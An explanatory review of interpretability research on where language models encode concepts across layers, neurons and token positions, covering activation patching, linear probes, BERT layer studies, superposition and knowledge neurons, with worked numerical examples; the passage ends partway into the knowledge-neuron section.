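# Distributed and localised encoding of concepts across the layers of large language models

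## What it means for a concept to be localised or distributed

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a great deal of text, to predict the next word. If asked which word means "the boundary of a surface", a capable model answers "edge". *The Mechanics of Conceptual Interpretation in GPT Models* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2024), the source of this example, uses thousands of such pairs to study how a model gets from a definition to a word. Researchers disagree about which parts of the model hold the link between the two. Some find it in a few identifiable layers or components, while others find that it depends on too many parts at once to be located in a particular few.

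A concept here is what a word or description stands for. Where a model stores its concepts matters for correcting its errors, removing information it should not contain, and auditing the information it does contain. All three go badly if an engineer works on one part of the model while another part holds a second copy of the same concept.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Among small models, Qwen2-0.5B has 24 layers and Phi-3-mini has 32.

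Each layer has two working parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens, so that the vector for "surface" can pick up something from the earlier word "boundary". (It does not work the other way round. In models that predict the next word, a token draws only on the tokens before it.) Its MLP sublayer, also called the feed-forward sublayer, then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds something to it:

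hidden state after layer *l* = hidden state after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The hidden state is the vector the model holds for one token after a given layer. The residual stream is the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a passive channel between the sublayers. A neuron, in that paper and here, is a single number in one of these vectors.

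After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A word's vector depends on its context. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", which gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". So one cannot look up a single stored vector for a word and call it the concept. Researchers can look for a concept either in the model's weights, which are fixed after training, or in the hidden states, which the weights produce anew for each text.

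In this design, the model computes its answer only from the final token's hidden state at the last layer, so that state must contain enough information to produce "edge". Finding the concept there is therefore expected, and the interesting claims are about where it comes from.

### Activation patching

Researchers learn which parts of a model matter by interfering with them. In ablation, they set a part's output to zero and see what stops working. This method is blunt because a part may carry many kinds of information at once, including the fact that the text is in English, and zeroing it destroys them all. Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run, and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which can easily be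 adapted to define "localised" and "distributed".

An experimenter runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "the boundary of a surface" (answer: "edge") and "the middle of a surface" (answer: "centre"). The experimenter saves the activations from the first run. During the second run, the experimenter replaces the activation at one chosen place, such as the hidden state of the second word after layer 12, with the saved one. If the answer moves from "centre" towards "edge", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two concepts. The experimenter then repeats the test for every layer, token or head of interest.

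The usual measure of how far the answer moved is the logit difference, here the logit of "edge" minus the logit of "centre". In an invented example, the difference is +4 on the first prompt and −2 on the second, and the patch raises the second run to +1. That covers 3 of the 6 points between the two runs, so the patch has recovered half the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure to the alternatives because it registers partial effects, ignores parts that raise both words equally, and suits a network whose parts work by addition. They consider probabilities less suitable because the same +2 push on a logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, a patch that simply damages the model will also raise the logit difference, because it lowers the logit of "centre", the word the second prompt favoured, even though it has carried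 over nothing about edges. Looking at each logit separately as well helps to detect this.

Patching also detects only the parts of a model that respond to differences between the two prompts. Both definitions above mention a surface, so patching would miss a part that handles surfaces, even if the model's output depends heavily on it.

Copying an activation from the clean run, which gives the answer under study, into the other run tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to restore "edge". Copying in the other direction tests whether the clean run's own activation is *necessary*, since replacing it should then break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit that the two tests can disagree. Suppose some late part of the model produces "edge" only when one earlier part supplies "boundary" and another supplies "of a surface". Restoring either earlier part alone does nothing,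 so the sufficiency test finds neither, while the necessity test finds both. Now suppose instead that either earlier part is enough on its own. Breaking one changes nothing because the other still produces the answer, so the necessity test finds neither.

An experimenter who tests parts one at a time and in only one direction can fail to find a concept that two parts hold between them. In real models, some attention heads do little until another head fails, and then take over part of its work. In one set of experiments that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution. Tests of sufficiency can instead overstate a part's role when the patch goes in at a late layer. An activation copied from layer 20 of the clean run already contains the results of all the earlier layers in that run, so it can restore the answer without the parts that computed most of it.

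*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that a value copied in by patching may not fit its new surroundings, and that a behaviour may depend on a set of directions when the experimenter has moved only one vector. It recommends combining patching with ablation, prompts not used in the original search, and control patches from unrelated states, which is more evidence than many localisation claims have.

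### Distributed over what?

The contrast between local and distributed storage is much older than language models. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described the simplest scheme as giving each entity its own unit, such as one for chimpanzees and one for onions. They argued instead for representing each entity as a pattern of activity over many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. They favoured this scheme because it helps a network generalise. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections of all the units active for "chimpanzee", it also partly learns this about gorillas, because the two patterns overlap. The network also doesn't need to find a spare unit for each new concept. The drawback is that a particular item has no single location in the network.

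They thought localisation was still possible. Different modules could handle very different kinds of thing, with distributed patterns inside each module. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". So even in 1986, whether a concept counted as localised or distributed depended on the size of the part one considered.

A concept in a transformer can be distributed over layers, over the attention heads within a layer, over neurons or over token positions. Whether it is distributed in one of these ways doesn't determine whether it is distributed in the others. Schüle calls the spread within a layer horizontal and the spread across layers vertical. Two studies disagree less than they appear to when one measures spread over layers and the other measures spread over neurons.

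For the definition-to-word task, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a shared subspace, meaning a common set of directions, whose internal structure persists from the middle layers to the late ones. This encoding can be called distributed because it spans several layers, or localised because it lies in a stable set of directions.

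A concept can also be localised or distributed across token positions, though this case is less familiar. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 concrete nouns and patched the resulting states into a prompt that did not describe the object. When he copied the states of all the description's tokens, information about the name came through clearly from the middle layers. When he copied only the state at the last token of the prompt, halfway up the model, little came through. At that depth, the description's content seems to be still spread across its own tokens and not yet gathered at the position where the model will produce the name. But he notes that copying every token's state may be close to giving the model the description again, in which case the result is little evidence of a concept already formed.

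Localisation is harder to define for neurons, because a model can represent a property by a direction, a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, instead of by a single neuron. Multiplying each neuron's activity by its weight in the pattern and adding up the results gives the projection, which measures how strongly the property is present.

A concept can lie along a single direction and still be spread across many neurons. In a layer with four neurons, for example, a concept might lie along the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the current activity is (1, 1, 1, 1), its projection onto that direction is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Setting one neuron to zero reduces the projection to 1.5, so three quarters of the signal survives. If the concept lay in the first neuron alone, along (1, 0, 0, 0), setting that neuron to zero would remove the signal entirely. If the concept were spread evenly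 over 1,000 neurons, it would still occupy a single direction, but losing any one neuron would reduce the projection by only 0.1%, which few experiments would detect.

Deleting the neuron can also disturb other concepts. Suppose a second concept lies along (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The original activity has a projection of 0 on this direction, so the concept is absent. Deleting the first neuron changes the projection to −0.5, which disturbs a concept the experimenter was not studying. Subtracting the first concept's direction from the activity would have removed that concept completely and left the second at 0. Real models represent more properties than they have neurons by letting such directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, so deleting a neuron is likely to cause disturbances of this kind.

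Mueller and colleagues are cautious about treating directions as the right unit, because each kind of unit has practical drawbacks. A model has few enough layers to test them all, but each layer does so many jobs that a positive result explains little. Neurons are more precise, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, and a layer with *n* neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups of them, far too many to test. There are infinitely many directions, and finding a useful one requires fitting new weights that are not part of the model. The fitting can go wrong, and it doesn't show whether the model itself uses the resulting direction.

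### Three kinds of localisation

Even with the unit settled, "the concept is localised here" can mean three different things, each with its own kind of evidence.

Representational localisation means that a few parts of the model are enough to read the concept out. For example, an experimenter might train a probe, a small classifier, on the hidden states of one layer and find that it can identify which word a definition describes. This shows that the layer contains the information, but ten other layers may contain it equally. To claim that the information is *mainly* in that layer, the experimenter needs to compare it with the other layers using the same probe.

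A concept is causally localised if intervening on a few parts of the model changes how it uses the concept while leaving the rest of its behaviour mostly intact. Patching is one way to test this. A causal claim should state whether those parts are necessary, sufficient or both.

Editable localisation means that updating only a small region of the weights can change the concept, so that the model from then on answers the definition of "edge" with a different word. The change should persist when the definition is reworded, for example as "the line where a surface ends", and should not affect "centre". A successful edit proves that the region can control the answer, but not that the link between definition and word was originally there, since an update late in the model can override the output of earlier layers. Showing that a region is special requires testing updates of the same size in other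 regions.

None of these implies either of the others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this for reading and intervening with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could be driving both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusals, then intervening at that layer has an effect on the prompts tested. Calling the layer *the* mechanism of refusal would need more evidence, since interventions elsewhere might have the same effect.

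*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) covers models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. One of its experiments looks for neurons specific to Chinese or English, so it tests languages rather than concepts. Ranking neurons by how strongly they fire for a language gives a different order from ranking them by how much disturbing them would hurt the model's predictions. A neuron can therefore be very active for a language but contribute little to the model's predictions in that language.

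Some experiments intervene on the model but measure the effect with a probe. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), a study of relations between words, tests sufficiency by injecting learned features into neutral inputs and necessity by removing them from inputs where the relation holds. Its logit difference records how strongly a probe favours the right relation over its nearest rival, so the result is direct evidence about what later becomes readable but only indirect evidence about what the model would write.

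A claim of any kind that a concept is localised or distributed means little unless it states the unit and the budget, which is the number of parts the experimenter allows. In the four-neuron example, removing one direction removes the whole signal, while removing one neuron removes a quarter of it, so whether one part is enough depends on whether the parts are directions or neurons. Budgets in different units also can't be compared directly. Three layers may contain many thousands of neurons, so a finding that three layers suffice is no more "localised" than a finding that fifty neurons do, and probably much less.

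Localisation is better measured as a curve than as a yes or no. The curve shows how much of the effect the experimenter gets with one part, with five, with fifty. Heimersheim and Nanda judge circuits this way, and count 80% of a model's performance from 1% of its components as more impressive than 90% from 10%. The concept is localised in that unit if the curve rises steeply at the start, and distributed if it climbs slowly. The curve also depends on the prompts, so one set of definitions may give a steep curve where another, for the same words, does not.

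### Why definitions, and what they leave out

Most work on where models store knowledge has used facts, such as the city a landmark stands in. Concepts are harder to specify, but dictionary definitions offer a manageable way to study them. The reverse-dictionary task gives a model a definition and asks for the word. The answer is short and easy to mark, and the model cannot copy it from the prompt because the word does not appear there. One concept can also have many descriptions, so an experimenter can vary the wording while keeping the meaning the same. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", which both lead to "moon".

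Definitions also have a structure that researchers can look for inside the model. Aljaafari and colleagues follow the traditional approach of dividing a definition into a broader class and the features that distinguish the thing from the rest of that class. For example, a service is "work done by one person or group that benefits another". The class is work, and the distinguishing features are that one person or group does it and another benefits. In the definition of "edge", the class is boundary and the distinguishing feature is that it belongs to a surface. An experimenter can test which of these parts a given layer responds to, and whether the model has to combine them.

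Models are good enough at the task for the question to be worth asking. Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on descriptions of everyday objects. The model named the exact word 79.5% of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5% with 24. They also tried to mislead it by including an example that paired the description they were about to ask about with a meaningless label. The model repeated the label when that was the only example, but moved towards the right word as they added correct examples for other concepts. This shift is hard to explain if the model only matches the question to the nearest example in the prompt.

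A model that finds the right word for a dictionary definition may be remembering the definition, since dictionary entries are all over the web and the exact wording may have been in its training data. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore used freshly written descriptions as his main test, and used entries from WordNet, a large lexical database, only for comparison. Rewording can lower accuracy. When Aljaafari and colleagues had ChatGPT write alternative definitions close in meaning to the originals, their model, GPT-J-6B, found the word for only about 42% of them. A model that finds "edge" from one phrasing but not from another lacks the full concept, or at least has poor access to it.

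Failure at the task is also ambiguous. Cárdenas Piepereit set aside the cases where a model could not produce an object's name but still picked the right description from four options. Speakers with a word on the tip of their tongue do much the same, though he insists that this is only an analogy. For these objects, a map of where the model finds the *word* would not show whatever knowledge the model has of the concept.

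Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that definitions do not fully capture a concept. The definition of "odd" as "numerically indivisible by two" is about as complete as a definition can be, since it is true of all odd numbers and of nothing else. But defining "edge" as "the boundary of a surface" leaves out that edges can be sharp, that one can fall off them, and that a company can have one over its rivals. Definitions convey appearance especially poorly. When Xu and colleagues compared the model's vectors with human judgements of which objects are alike, the largest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape. They also caution that a model writing ordinary text works token by token and need not draw on the representations that a definition evokes.

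## Reading concepts out of each layer

The simplest way to look for a concept inside a model is to read it out of the hidden states with probes, one layer at a time. Most probes have tested for grammar, facts, word senses or features of objects rather than dictionary definitions, so their results apply to definitions only by analogy.

### Training a probe

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) used 300 objects and 20 features that people had listed for them, such as being edible. Bogdan gave the 28-layer model Llama-3.2-3B short texts such as "An apple" and saved the hidden state for the object at every layer. Without changing the language model, he then trained a separate classifier for each layer and feature to predict from the hidden state whether an object had the feature. He trained on five sixths of the objects, tested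 on the rest, and rotated the groups until he had tested on every object.

A linear probe computes a projection of the hidden state, using learned weights. In logistic regression, a common choice, a standard function then turns the projection into a probability:

P(edible) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* the list of learned weights and *b* a learned constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. In effect, it searches for a direction along which edible things score high and inedible things score low.

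In Bogdan's experiment, average test accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7, fell, and rose again in the final layers. When the task was instead to detect whether two things were related, such as a church and an organ, accuracy peaked in layers 8 to 12. For analogies between two pairs of things, it peaked in layers 10 to 15. Higher accuracy at a later layer shows only that a linear classifier can extract the feature more easily there. The peaks therefore suggest, but don't prove, that the model computes the properties of a thing such as an apple in the first quarter of its layers and computes relations between things later.

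### The centre of gravity in BERT

The best-known result of this kind comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), a study of Google's older model BERT. BERT learned to fill in missing words, and each of its tokens can draw on the words after it as well as those before it. The study's eight tasks ranged from naming a word's part of speech to deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

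Instead of training one probe per layer, they gave a single probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and let training choose the weights. The weights add up to 1. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under those weights:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s_ℓ

where s_ℓ is the weight on layer ℓ. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 on layers 4, 5 and 6 give a centre of gravity of 5. (Patching results allow a similar average.) This gives a task a single depth but hides how widely its weights are spread. In the 24-layer version of BERT, equal weights on the input and every layer give 12, and so does putting all the weight on layer 12. Tenney and colleagues therefore also measured how far the weights were from equal.

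For their second measure, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these gains, and called the result the expected layer.

Grammatical tasks were solved in earlier layers than semantic ones, and their weights were concentrated on a few layers, while the weights for semantic tasks were spread more evenly. For two semantic tasks, classifying the relation between two nouns and identifying properties of the participants in an event, the weights were close to equal across layers and the score kept improving almost to the top of the model. Tenney and colleagues left open whether meaning is inherently harder to localise or BERT represents these two tasks badly.

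Later work has cast doubt on this ordering. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, pointed out that test examples tend to need more layers when they require linking words that are far apart. They compared identifying grammatical dependencies between words with recognising names. For any given distance between words, the grammatical task had the lower expected layer. But if all the grammatical examples involved long distances and all the name examples short ones, the order reversed. By varying the mix of distances, they could produce 196 different orderings of seven tasks.

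Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, found that the centres of gravity correlated only weakly with the supposed order from grammar to meaning (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). The expected layers correlated with it strongly (0.933), but Niu and colleagues consider that number uninterpretable because the three most semantic tasks have no location to average. When they trained a probe that could weight the layers differently for each sentence, the preferred layer varied with the sentence and even with the random seed used in training, while the preferred token positions varied much less.

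Information about even a single grammatical task may be spread across the network. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one, and found information about parts of speech in different parts of the network. These criticisms mostly concern the order of the tasks. The original finding that semantic information is more evenly spread than grammatical information has held up better, and Niu and colleagues rely on it in their argument.

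### Facts and word senses in newer models

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained logistic-regression probes on every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used nine datasets of binary questions about facts, emotions and reasoning. They count a model as having a concept if a probe can tell the two answers apart, which is a looser sense of "concept" than the one tested with dictionary definitions.

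In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the probe for statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" scored 49% at the first layer, 93% a quarter of the way up and 99.7% at the halfway point. Puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips gave 55%, 62% and 92% at the same depths, then fell to 82% at the last layer. Questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning never got much above 74%. Jin and colleagues mark two points on each curve. The jumping point is the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before, and the converging point is meant to show where accuracy levels off. (Read literally, their formula picks the last layer with a change of under 3%, which would be the end of a plateau and not its beginning.)

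They conclude that models acquire harder concepts in deeper layers. This is partly circular, because they sorted the datasets into easy and complex by how early the probes succeeded. They also measured difficulty independently, by counting how many questions three models answered correctly, but this produces a different division. The models were less accurate at detecting sarcasm and judging common-knowledge claims, which are classed as easy, than at two of the three complex tasks.

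The common-knowledge dataset also shows why a probe needs a baseline. In the LLaMA model, probe accuracy on this dataset was 74% at the first layer and 75% at the halfway point, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the model understands the task in its shallow layers. But they also report that F1, which is near 0 when a probe finds almost none of the positive cases, rose from 0.03 to 0.48 between the same two layers. The first-layer probe was probably giving nearly every statement the more common label, so accuracy barely reflects the later improvement.

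Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, tested something closer to a concept, namely whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They measured the cosine similarity of the word's two hidden states at each of Llama 2's 32 layers, without training a classifier. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They counted the meanings as the same if the similarity exceeded a threshold tuned on 638 separate sentence pairs. Guessing would score 50% on the 1,400 test pairs, and people score about 80%.

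The best layer depended heavily on where they looked:

| Input and token | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence once, read at the word | 11 | 63.6% |
| The sentence twice, read at the word's second appearance | 8 | 68.1% |
| A prompt asking what the word means, read at the final colon | 21 | 72.7% |

Repeating the sentence helps because the state at a token cannot include information from later words. In "the bank of the river", the state at "bank" contains nothing about the river until the model reads the phrase a second time. Accuracy at the word itself rose and then fell with depth, while accuracy at the colon, where the model is about to produce a word for the meaning, rose towards the upper layers. Liu and colleagues infer that the lower layers process the meaning of the current word and the upper ones predict the next. So a claim that word meaning is in layer 8 or layer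 21 is incomplete without the token position. The colon is the closer parallel to the reverse-dictionary task, because both require the model to assemble a meaning at the point where it will produce the word.

Sometimes a probe needs more than one token to read out a concept reliably. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026), probes on Llama-based models separated classes of drugs almost perfectly when given the sum of the hidden states over all the tokens naming the drug group, but did substantially worse on individual tokens. This suggests that the category is distributed over token positions, although the sum may also help by giving the probe all the pieces of the name at once.

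### Averaging sentences that share a meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found directions for grammar and meaning by averaging, without training a classifier. They studied DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 English sentences of at most ten words. One was "We must carefully observe the rules". It has the same sequence of parts of speech as "We can barely see the stars", but an unrelated meaning, and it has the same meaning as "The rules must be followed with care", but a different form.

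Averaging the vectors of many sentences that share only their grammar tends to cancel their differences in meaning and leave the pattern they share. Acevedo and colleagues call this average the syntax centroid. To get the semantic centroid, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages, which share its meaning but few of its words. They left the original sentence and its paraphrase out of both averages so that subtracting a centroid could not trivially remove what they were comparing.

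They then removed from each sentence vector *X* whatever lay along the direction of its centroid *S*:

X − (X·S / |S|²) S

If X is (3, 1) and S is (2, 0), the part of X along S is (3, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1).

They measured similarity by finding each original sentence's nearest neighbour among the other originals, then checking whether the paraphrases of those two sentences were also close neighbours. The score is 0 when the two sets of neighbours are unrelated and close to 1 when they match. They represented each sentence by its last few tokens, either placed end to end or averaged.

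When the token vectors were concatenated, similarity between sentences with the same grammar stayed above 0.7 at every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Averaging the token vectors instead, which discards word order, weakened the grammatical signal and strengthened the semantic one. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, gave broadly the same results, though in Gemma the layers with high paraphrase similarity came earlier and were followed by a dip.

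Removing the centroid for meaning or grammar reduced the corresponding similarity. Removing the meaning centroid left grammatical similarity largely intact, but removing the grammar centroid also lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that grammar carries some information that meaning depends on, such as where each noun stands in relation to the verb.

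They checked this with two simpler tests. A linear classifier had to name a sentence's grammatical pattern, and a search had to place the true paraphrase among the three sentences nearest to the original. The scores are for the best layer in each case:

| Removed from the sentence | Grammatical pattern | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Its own semantic centroid | 85% | 66% |
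| Its own syntax centroid | 10% | 90% |
| An unrelated semantic centroid | 85% | 83% |
| An unrelated syntax centroid | 81% | 85% |

The averages clearly capture something specific, since unrelated centroids had little effect. Removing one direction per sentence almost wiped out the grammatical pattern, but the search still found the paraphrase two times in three among about 2,000 candidates, so much of what identifies a sentence's meaning must lie outside that direction. The two centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the central layers. The asymmetry between grammar and meaning depends somewhat on the measure, because removing grammar slightly improved the paraphrase search but had led to a loss on the neighbourhood measure.

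Acevedo and colleagues studied whole sentences, which express more than a single concept. They also did not intervene while the model was generating text, so they cannot say whether DeepSeek-V3 uses the directions they found.

### When similar states give different predictions

In the late layers, similar hidden states can still lead to different predictions. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words such as "bank" and "mouse" in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. At each layer they measured the cosine distance between a word's hidden states in two contexts. They also converted each state directly into next-word probabilities, a technique called the logit lens, and measured how much the two sets of probabilities differed. The hidden states were furthest apart in the middle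 layers and partly came together again in the late ones, but the predictions differed most in the final layers.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the states for the two senses of "bank" in a middle layer are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles and so have a cosine similarity of 0. Later layers add 9 to the first number in both contexts, giving (10, 1) and (10, −1). The similarity is now 99/101, or 0.98, although the difference between the states has not changed. If the model then computes some word's logit as 5 times the second number, that logit is +5 in one context and −5 in the other. A linear probe would also still separate the senses perfectly. The neighbourhood measure of Acevedo and colleagues avoids this particular problem, because adding the same vector to every sentence's state doesn't change the ranking of neighbours.

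Scott and colleagues also swapped states between contexts and found that late-layer states still determined the output, so the model has not discarded the distinction. But, like any patch at a late layer, the swap doesn't show that the late layers themselves make the distinction.

The geometric half of the finding is less secure. One of their sentence pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In both sentences, the words that best show which meaning is intended come after "bank", where they cannot affect its hidden state, so much of the measured distance must come from other differences in the preceding text. They controlled for word position in the Llama model, but position is only one such difference. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) partly supports the geometric finding. It uses a score that is lower when a model separates word senses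 better. In LLaMA-2-13B, the score was 0.26 at layer 10 and had risen back to 0.48 by layer 20. In the 12-layer GPT-2, however, the best separation came at the last layer.

### From a curve to a location

The residual stream carries forward whatever a layer adds to it, unless a later layer cancels it. A probe for a concept could therefore succeed at every layer even if a single layer added all the information it uses, so its success doesn't show that the concept is distributed over all the layers.

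Two hypothetical models both end up representing a concept as a signal along some direction, with strength 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. In the first model, layer 1 adds the whole signal, while in the second, each of the first five layers adds a fifth of it. Random variation from other information in the residual stream has a standard deviation of 0.05 at every layer. A probe sets its threshold halfway between the average signal with the concept and the average without it, and half of the test examples contain the concept.

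| After layer | Signal, layer 1 adds everything | Probe accuracy | Signal, five layers add a fifth each | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.2 | 98% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.4 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.6 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |

No real experiment would distinguish these two accuracy curves, because accuracy reaches its maximum long before the signal is complete. Doubling the variation helps only a little. The second model then scores 84%, 98% and 99.9% after its first three layers, so its curve still flattens before the last two fifths of the signal are added.

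The measures from the BERT study don't solve this. In both models, accuracy starts at 50% at the input and nearly all of the gain comes at layer 1. The expected layer is therefore 1.0 in one model and about 1.05 in the other, even though the second model's contributions centre on layer 3. The mixing weights are no more reliable. If the same signal is available at every layer, the probe gains little by weighting one layer above the others, so the weights could be nearly equal even if a single layer produced the signal. Tenney and colleagues had better evidence for their two most dispersed tasks, because scores kept rising as they added layers, which cannot happen if later layers only copy the signal forward. But the rise may come from different examples reaching the right answer at different depths, which would make the *task* distributed across layers without showing that any one concept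 is.

Probing each sublayer's output before it is added to the stream comes closer to answering the question. In the invented case, the signal would appear only in layer 1's output in the first model, but in five layers' outputs in the second. Bogdan trained separate probes on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. Results for the MLP outputs followed those for the stream, with a peak in layers 2 to 7. But the attention outputs also contained the object's features, even though a text like "An apple" gives attention nothing useful to combine. He suspects that the attention sublayers were partly re-expressing information already in the stream. A sublayer's output can therefore contain a concept that the sublayer did not create.

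Removing a layer's contribution is a more decisive test. Without layer 1's addition, the first model loses the signal entirely and the probe's accuracy falls to 50%, while the second model keeps a signal of 0.8 and the same probe still works.

### Whose knowledge is it?

A probe is a trained classifier, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned and not what the model represents. A hidden state in Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe has a weight for each, so it can fit almost any labelling of up to about 4,000 training examples, including a random one. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the model represents the concept, and accuracy on new examples still depends on how well the probe generalises. Niu and colleagues found a sign of this in the BERT results, where some probes with access to an additional layer did worse than those without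 it, although they had more information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising alone. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the language model corresponds to these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on this control task. Scores of 90% on the real task and 55% on the control are therefore much stronger evidence that the model encodes the concept than scores of 95% and 90%.

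Control tasks work well when the same words appear in training and testing. Memorising labels does not help when the probe is tested on objects it has never seen, as in Bogdan's experiment, but it can still be unclear what the probe's accuracy measures. Niu and colleagues cite an argument by Pimentel and others that a model cannot add linguistic information to a sentence by processing it, because everything it computes comes from that sentence. A powerful enough probe could therefore extract the concept from the input itself. On this view, the curve for "edible" shows how easily a linear probe can extract the concept from each layer, and it peaks at the layer where this is easiest.

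A model does not necessarily use a concept that a probe can easily read from its layers. In another experiment, Bogdan followed each short text with the same passage of unrelated filler, about 100 words long and ending in "explore". From the hidden state of that last word, probes could still predict facts about the opening sentence well above chance, and they did best in deeper layers than before. The filler is about thinking over a problem, so whether the sentence before it mentioned an apple can hardly affect which word comes next.

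## Neurons, attention heads and learned features

A concept encoded in a single layer could involve every neuron in that layer or only a few. Researchers have counted the neurons, attention heads or features that carry a concept, where features are directions that a second network learns to pick out. The counts differ widely, partly because the units differ and partly because several of the methods fix the count in advance.

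Most work on neurons studies the MLP sublayers. An MLP sublayer expands a token's vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each number separately through a function that removes most negative values, and combines the results into a vector that it adds to the residual stream. In the 12-layer version of BERT, the token's vector has 768 numbers and the expanded list has 3,072. Because the function acts on each number separately, there is some reason to expect individual numbers in the list to be meaningful. This reason doesn't apply to numbers in the residual stream, since one could rotate all its directions and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes.

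### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

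Representing five features as the directions of a regular pentagon works only if the features are rare enough that two non-neighbouring ones seldom occur together. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature present with strength 1 has a projection of 1 onto its own direction, 0.31 onto each of its two neighbours and −0.81 onto each of the other two. The network can remove the false signals by subtracting 0.31 from every projection and setting negative results to zero, which leaves 0.69 for the true feature and nothing for the rest. But if two non-neighbouring features are present together, their vectors add up to 0.62 times the direction of the feature between them. The network then reconstructs that absent feature and misses the two that are present.

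A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Most concepts are also rare. Few texts mention onions, for example. A language model can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons, and training favours doing so. Each neuron must then respond to several unrelated concepts, a property researchers call polysemanticity.

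Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for a single linear readout to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number of features active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, so "one direction per concept" is a simplification.

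### Knowledge neurons

The best-known case for compact storage concerns facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored every MLP neuron at the blank by its contribution to the right answer:

score = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

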